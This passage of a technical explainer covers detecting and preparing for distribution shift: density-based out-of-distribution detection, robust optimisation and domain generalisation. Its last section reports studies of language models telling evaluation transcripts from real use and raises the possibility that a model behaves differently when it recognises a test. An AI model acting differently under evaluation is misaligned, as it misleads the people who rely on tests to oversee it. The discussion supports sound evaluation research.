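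The ratio of p(x) to a second density does not depend on the scale, because any stretching changes both densities at a point by the same factor. The second density has to describe how odd inputs are distributed, so the owner must state a guess about Q. Bishop's rule is the ratio rule with an unstated guess that odd inputs are spread evenly over whichever scale the owner uses.

### Typical inputs and blind spots

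Another response to the 2018 results is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In many dimensions, nearly all of a distribution's probability can lie in a region, called the typical set, that excludes the points of highest density. Their test compares an input's log density with the average for the training data. They report success on several of the pairs of image collections that had caused trouble. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) propose another test based on the same observation in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

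The typicality test detects some shifts much better than the low-density rule and others slightly worse. With 100 independent features, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, an input's squared distance from the centre is near 100. If the standard deviation halves, that distance drops to about 25, and the typicality test always flags the input while the low-density rule never does. If every mean instead rises by 0.5, the low-density rule flags about 50% of inputs and the typicality test about 42%.

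Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that every score involves such a trade-off. A score reduces each input to a single number, so it can completely hide a shift, as the distance from 0.25 did in the standard example. If different inputs share a score, there is some Q against which the detector's power equals its false-alarm rate, even if its owner knows P perfectly.

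In their example, P consists of two independent standard normal coordinates, and Q is the same distribution with the sign of the second coordinate flipped whenever the two signs differ. The flip changes neither a point's distance from the centre nor its density under P, so neither a low-density rule nor a typicality test can detect Q, even though the two signs always agree under Q and agree only half the time under P. Checking the signs in a batch of ten inputs would reveal the difference, because under P they would agree in all ten only about once in a thousand batches.

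### The dispute over house numbers

Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assign high density to images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models. They reject the explanation that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but lie outside its typical set.

They first argue that the typical set has no special status. In 100 tosses of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, a sequence of all heads is not typical, yet it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those 75-head sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability cannot justify leaving out the all-heads sequence.

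A small error in a model can make foreign images more probable than genuine ones. Suppose the true distribution covers a million images equally, and 10,000 foreign images should have probability zero. If the model instead spreads 1% of its probability equally over the foreign images, each has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million for each genuine image. The model still produces genuine images 99% of the time, and its average log probability on new genuine images is only 0.01 worse than perfect. With 100 foreign images, an error a hundredth as large has the same effect. Standard training rewards a high average log probability, which correcting this error would barely improve.

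This explanation assumes that the true distribution could never produce a house number, which Zhang and colleagues consider reasonable but untestable. If the assumption holds, a perfect model gives foreign images a density of zero on every scale, and Le Lan and Dinh's objection no longer applies. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions, and they doubt that the distributions are completely separate.

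The distributions of house numbers and animals may well not overlap, but the old and new scanners image the same anatomy, and in the standard example P and Q overlap everywhere. When distributions overlap, an inaccurate model of the training distribution can detect a shift better than the correct model. Zhang and colleagues treated one Glow model as the true distribution, trained a second on 40,000 images sampled from it, and used both to detect celebrity faces. The true model had an AUC of 0.96, and the less accurate copy had an AUC of 0.98.

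*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives a simpler case. The training data are normal with mean 0, the foreign data are normal with mean 2, and both have variance 1. Using the correct training density as the score gives an AUC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the training mean far below zero gives 0.92, the best possible, because its density falls steadily as x rises. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio of its density under Q to its density under P, which the density under P alone does not determine.

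The cause is still disputed. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists both explanations and a third, that low-level features common to many image collections dominate the density. The problem may also be largely confined to images, judging by the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

### Repairs and classifier scores

Researchers have proposed many corrections to the plain density. One subtracts a measure of the image's complexity, to remove the advantage of simple images. Another compares the density with that of a second model. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares these corrections with its own method on a model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

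| Foreign images | Plain density | Density ratio | Complexity correction | Frequency method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

The complexity correction fixes detection of the digits but fails on noise, which the plain density detects perfectly. Some methods did well on all eight foreign collections in the comparison. The frequency method scored at least 0.887 on each, and one older method scored at least 0.961. These results don't contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which guarantees only that some undetectable Q exists. They also don't show whether a method would miss the shift caused by a new scanner.

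Many detectors use a classifier instead of a density model and flag an input if the classifier's confidence is low or its internal features for that input lie far from those for the training data. Li and colleagues argue that neither result means that the input comes from outside the training distribution. Training a classifier to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both, so it may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence. Conversely, a classifier has low confidence on a photograph that shows several ImageNet objects, even though the photograph comes from the training distribution.

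In a test of 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, each threshold was set so that 95% of ordinary images passed. At those thresholds, scores based on the classifiers' outputs missed over 60% of the foreign images on average. In a test on text, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another let through more than 92% of examples from two other collections.

More training data can worsen detectors that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training sample grows, even though foreign inputs remain just as possible. Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data in an experiment with three classes. Larger models improve detection, but slowly. Even a classifier trained on both ordinary and foreign images, using features from the largest model they tried, had an AUC below 0.95 on a difficult collection.

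Giving the classifier an extra class for foreign inputs requires examples of such inputs, and choosing them requires a guess about Q. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of foreign objects. The network could then recognise bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice.

Another approach is to test batches instead of single inputs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this, and compares the responses of many parts of a density model rather than one final number.

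### When detection can be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines whether a learner can find a good detector when the training data contain only known classes but the test data may also contain unknown ones. It uses the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a problem is learnable if a learner's error gets close to the best achievable as the training sample grows. Fang derives a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. Some of the assumptions behind these negative results may not hold in practice, and Fang gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in certain practical settings.

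Perfect detection is impossible if the known and foreign inputs overlap, but a learner can fail even if they don't. Suppose that every image has a code between 1 and 1,000,000. The old scanner produces half of the codes, all equally often, and the new scanner produces the other half, with no pattern to the split. After 1,000 training images, the owner has seen only about 0.2% of the old scanner's codes, so almost every new image has an unfamiliar code, whichever scanner it came from. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best possible test has a power of about 5.01%, although a detector given both lists of codes would make no mistakes.

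With several million training images, the owner would have seen nearly all the old codes and could detect the new scanner almost perfectly. But no fixed sample size is enough for every possible number of codes. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) therefore distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size must work for all distributions, from non-uniform learnability, where the size may depend on the distribution. Under the weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for all the learnable cases. But some problems remain unlearnable in both senses when the known and foreign inputs never overlap.

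## Preparing for a test distribution not yet seen

Before the new scanner arrives, the hospital can't tell from its archive whether the scanner's images will differ from the old ones. It can still prepare for a shift, but only by making a guess about Q that the archive can't supply. It can assume that only certain test distributions are possible and calculate how badly the model might do on them, or it can try the model on a stand-in sample, such as altered copies of old images.

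### The worst case near the training distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) judges a decision by its worst average result over a set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, in which a seller must decide how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

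For a model, the loss ℓ is the cost of its prediction on one labelled image. If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the error rate. A common choice of set is the KL ball, which contains every Q whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from P is at most some radius r. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the worst average loss in this ball is

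$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r} \mathrm{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\tau>0}\left\{\tau \ln \mathrm{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\tau}\right] + \tau r\right\},$$

where "inf" means the lowest value that the expression can reach or approach as τ varies. The right-hand side, called the dual, contains no Q, so the owner can estimate it from held-out training data.

Half of the proof is short. For any bounded function f,

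$$\mathrm{E}_Q[f] \le \ln \mathrm{E}_P\!\left[e^{f}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

which follows from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan that Kuhn and colleagues also prove. Setting f to ℓ/τ and multiplying by τ shows that every τ gives an upper limit on the loss. For the other half, Hu and Hong construct a Q that reaches the lowest of these limits. It multiplies the probability of each labelled image by e to the power ℓ/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

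Suppose a model has a 5% error rate in training, and the owner sets r to 0.125, the divergence in the standard example. The dual becomes

$$\tau \ln\left(0.95 + 0.05\,e^{1/\tau}\right) + 0.125\,\tau.$$

This is 20.7% when τ is 1 and 20.1% when τ is 0.5. The minimum is 19.0%, when τ is about 0.67. Under the worst Q, each image that the model misclassifies is about 3.8 times as common, which raises the error rate from 5% to 19%.

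The standard example has the same divergence but cannot raise the error rate to 19%, which takes a Q tailored to the model's mistakes. Raising the mean brightness by 0.5 increases the error rate to 12.6% if the mistakes are the brightest 5% of training images, and lowers it to 1.6% if they are the darkest 5%.

| Radius of the ball | Worst error rate, 5% in training | Worst error rate, 1% in training |
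|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 5.5% |
| 0.125 | 19% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 22% |
| 1 | 56% | 36% |
| 3 | 100% | 77% |

At every radius in the table, the model with fewer mistakes in training also has the lower worst-case error. Hu and Hong prove more generally that the choice that minimises the probability of failure under P also minimises the worst-case probability of failure in the ball. If all mistakes count equally, DRO therefore gives the owner a more cautious error estimate without changing which model is best.

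It can change which model is chosen when some mistakes have higher losses than others. Suppose model A makes a mistake with a loss of 1 on 5% of images, and model B makes one with a loss of 10 on 0.4%. Their average training losses are 0.05 and 0.04, so B looks better. With a radius of 0.125, their worst-case average losses are 0.19 and 0.66, so A is the safer choice. To train a robust model, the owner minimises the dual over τ and the model's parameters together, which gives extra weight to training images with high losses.

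Very large losses can make the method useless. If the loss in the standard example is e to the power x, its average under P is only 1.65, but its worst average is infinite for any positive radius. This is because Q can have a tiny probability of an enormous loss and still diverge very little from P.

### How large the set should be

The training data can help the owner choose the radius if the owner only wants to allow for errors in estimating P. Those errors shrink as the archive grows, so the radius can too. But adding more images from the old scanner doesn't bring the new scanner's distribution any closer. The impossibility proof for detection also shows that the radius needed to cover a shift can't be learned from the training sample alone.

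Hu and Hong acknowledge that there may be no practical guideline for choosing the radius r, but they relate it to a failure probability of e to the power −r, using a standard cautious approximation to constraints that may fail occasionally. A tolerance of 5% then corresponds to a radius of 3.0. This doesn't help much here, because at that radius a model with a 5% error rate could be wrong every time. A hospital could instead base the radius on the differences among its past scanners, but that is still an assumption about the next scanner.

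A KL ball of any radius excludes inputs that are impossible under P, such as images from the fourth make of scanner. The restriction is severe if the owner centres the ball on the archive itself, because every Q in the ball is then a reweighting of the archived images. Such a Q can represent a population in which dense breasts are more common, but it cannot contain a new image.

The KL ball can also exclude concept shift. In the earlier example, the brightness above which an image shows cancer moves from 0 to 0.5. A healthy image with a brightness of 0.3 is impossible under P but possible after the shift, so the shifted distribution lies outside every KL ball around P. The model makes no mistakes in training, so its worst error rate in the ball is zero at any radius, but its error rate after the shift is 19%.

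Reversing the order of P and Q in the KL divergence allows the test distribution to include inputs that the archive lacks. If the owner limits KL(P||Q) to 0.125, a make missing from the archive can supply up to 11.8% of the test images. The archive can't be used to measure the loss on those images, so the owner has to assume a value.

### Moving images instead of reweighting them

The Wasserstein distance instead allows inputs to change. In its simplest form, it is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping a pile of sand. In the standard example, the distance is 0.5 because every observation can move up by that amount. For the two scanners, one recording only odd brightness values and the other only even ones, the distance is one brightness unit, whereas the KL divergence is infinite.

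The model that flags every image above 0 makes no mistakes in training. If a scanner can change the brightness of an image but not whether the woman has cancer, the model's worst error rate within a Wasserstein radius of only 0.01 is 12.6%. The worst Q results from moving every image within about 0.16 of the cutoff just across it, which uses up the whole radius.

This result depends on how the owner measures distance. Shifting a mammogram sideways by a few pixels can change many pixel values without affecting the diagnosis, while a small change at the edge of a lump might affect it. The radius is also an assumption.

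### Training on several environments

A model owner with data from several hospitals can look for patterns that hold in all of them. This is called domain generalisation, and each source of data is called a domain or environment. Specialised methods for domain generalisation assume that some relation between inputs and labels is invariant, meaning that it stays the same in every environment, including the one where the model will be used.

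Colored MNIST is a standard test of this idea. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses a version in which a model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the link between colour and label changes during training. The table shows how often two simple rules would be right.

| Rule | First half of training | Second half | Test |
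|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Use the colour | 90% | 60% | 10% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied almost entirely on colour. A method that looks for invariance should rely more on shape, because the reliability of colour changed between the two halves of the training data. But if colour had predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both halves, the training data would have contained no evidence that it was unreliable.

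*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

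Settings such as the learning rate can affect the results as much as the method does. An owner without test data has to choose them using the training domains. The table shows average accuracy under three ways of choosing these settings.

| Images for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from all training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% |
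| Images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. A version of DRO that gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors averaged 65.5% accuracy in the first comparison. Its possible Qs are all mixtures of the training domains, so they don't include a domain of cartoons when the training domains are photographs and sketches.

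On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5% when the settings were chosen using images from the hidden domain. When the settings were chosen using only held-out images from the training domains, the accuracies were 51.8% and 52.0%, respectively. Invariant risk minimisation could find the stable pattern with the right settings, but images from the training domains were not enough to identify those settings.

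Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their ordinary training outperformed earlier published results for specialised methods. They suspect the improvement came from larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation, which adds cropped, recoloured and otherwise altered copies of training images. The specialised methods might also have improved with these techniques, so the study doesn't rule them out, but it shows that a gain over a poorly tuned baseline is weak evidence that a method helps. Choosing settings, like choosing a method, requires an assumption about the hidden domain that the training data can't confirm.

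### Training a model to silence a shift detector

Invariant risk minimisation needs data that are already divided into environments. Majumdar's method, deceptive risk minimisation (DRM), needs only the order in which the data arrived. The idea is to reduce each input to features in which no shift is visible, and to make predictions from those features. Training works as follows:

1. An encoder network converts the training inputs into features, in their original order.
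2. A conformal martingale bets against "no shift" on the sequence of features. It scores each input by the distance from its features to their nearest neighbour in the sequence so far.
3. The training procedure adds the bettor's average wealth, multiplied by a weight, to the model's ordinary loss.
4. It adjusts the encoder and the classifier to reduce this total, and repeats the process.

Majumdar replaces ranks with smooth approximations because standard training methods cannot use values that change in jumps. The detector compares features only within the same class to handle changes in how each class's inputs look.

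On Colored MNIST, DRM did about as well as invariant risk minimisation, which was also given the time of the change. In a simulated robot task, the training data were 300 demonstrations of putting a red block into a bowl, and the colours of the table and bowl changed slightly after each hundred. The detector reacted strongly to the first change in the raw images and in the features of an ordinarily trained network, but not in the DRM features. When the test exaggerated the colour changes, the ordinary network's performance dropped sharply, but the DRM network's did not.

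A third experiment had two input features. One agreed with the label 75% of the time in both training and test. The other was more reliable in training, became gradually less so, and then disagreed with the label 90% of the time in the test. Majumdar reports that DRM nearly reached the 75% accuracy possible with the stable feature. However, an appendix gives lower figures for the same task, averaged over five training runs per setting. Test accuracy was 63% with the weight and sequence length listed for the main experiment, and between 56% and 72% with other weights. The weight with the best test result had the worst training result, so an owner without test data would have had no reason to choose it.

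The method can also hide the changes in training without preparing the model for those it meets in use. If training varied only the green and blue in the robot's surroundings, the features could still depend on red. Majumdar constructs a subtler case in which the encoder recognises a bowl by low green and high blue values. All the training bowls fit this rule and none of the tables do, so the detector detects nothing. In the test, the bowl is mostly green and the table mostly blue, so the encoder misidentifies the table as the bowl.

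Hiding a shift is useful only if the shift doesn't matter. During training, the ordinary loss discourages the encoder from discarding anything that helps to predict the labels, but it doesn't protect information that becomes important later. Suppose small brightness changes were harmless in the archive, but a new scanner produces images so bright that they obscure tumours. An encoder trained to ignore brightness might hide that change from any monitor that uses its features. The owner therefore also needs to monitor the raw images or separate summaries of them.

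### Stress tests as guesses about Q

A stress test measures a model's error on a stand-in sample from some distribution S, such as the sharpened mammograms of Roschewitz and colleagues. An owner can run several stress tests and use the worst result. The model's error on any mixture of the tested distributions can't be higher than its error on the worst one, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the separate errors. The error could still be higher under a shift that nobody thought of.

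If the labels depend on the inputs in the same way under S and Q, the error rates satisfy

$$|\mathrm{err}_Q - \mathrm{err}_S| \le \mathrm{TV}(Q,S),$$

where TV is the total variation between the two input distributions. A classifier that separates stand-in inputs from real ones provides information about this distance. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If the hospital simulates the new scanner's images and a classifier later tells them from the real ones 60% of the time, the total variation is at least 0.2. The stress test could then be wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

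A classifier that does no better than chance is weaker evidence, since a stronger one might find a difference. Even when a classifier succeeds, the difference it finds may not affect the model. The comparison also needs some real inputs, so before deployment the owner can only compare the stand-in with a substitute for real use.

### Evaluation prompts and real use

Before release, developers test language models on prompts that stand in for what users will ask. Several studies have measured how well language models themselves can tell these tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Some were ordinary chats, and others were agentic, meaning the model used tools to carry out a task such as coding.

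Twelve models acted as judges. Each read a transcript and answered up to five closed questions, such as whether the output was more likely to serve a user or to be scored. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the data to choose the best combination of questions for each judge from a pool of 20, because questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another.

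The AUC for telling evaluations from real use ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, with OpenAI's models rising from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. An earlier study, Needham and colleagues (2025), used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the best AUC among nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts.

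Other researchers examine a model's internal values instead of asking it questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these values, to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In all six models tested, the probe had an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models separate the two better and the improvement follows a power law.

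For the owner, an AUC sets a lower limit on how different the two collections are. If it equals A, the total variation is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

An AUC of 0.76 therefore implies a total variation of at least 0.31, and an AUC of 0.89 implies at least 0.53. If a model behaves badly in 1% of its evaluations and the total variation is 0.53 or more, the bound in the previous subsection can't rule out a rate of 54% in real use. This is an extreme case and not a forecast, since the model may behave the same way on both kinds of prompt.

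These figures partly reflect a difference in the mix of tasks. In the evaluation set, 24% of transcripts were agentic, compared with 44% of the real ones, so a judge could reach an AUC of about 0.60 using only whether each transcript was agentic. The owner can correct for a known difference like this by reweighting. If a model misbehaves in 1% of chats and 5% of agentic tasks, its average rate is 2.0% with the evaluation mix and 2.8% with the deployment mix.

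Li and colleagues also had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own text did not remove the effect. The researchers recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the judge, or applying a statistical correction when these are unavailable. The AUCs above do not include this correction.

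The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 usually classified one set of coding tasks as evaluations when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about the motive behind them. A task can be useful work and still look as if it came from a benchmark. Asking about evaluation may also make a judge more suspicious. This doesn't affect the AUC if it raises all scores equally, but it can if it raises some transcripts' scores more than others. The method assumes that the judges answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

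A high AUC shows that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. There is some evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering models' internal signals associated with evaluation changed their safety-related behaviour. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, or worse because it judges that a simulation has no real consequences.

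Li and colleagues therefore recommend publishing an evaluation's results with a measure of how recognisable the evaluation is. Their real-use transcripts came from public sources and probably don't match any one provider's traffic. A provider with permission to analyse its users' conversations could use those conversations in the same comparison, and repeat it as users' requests change.
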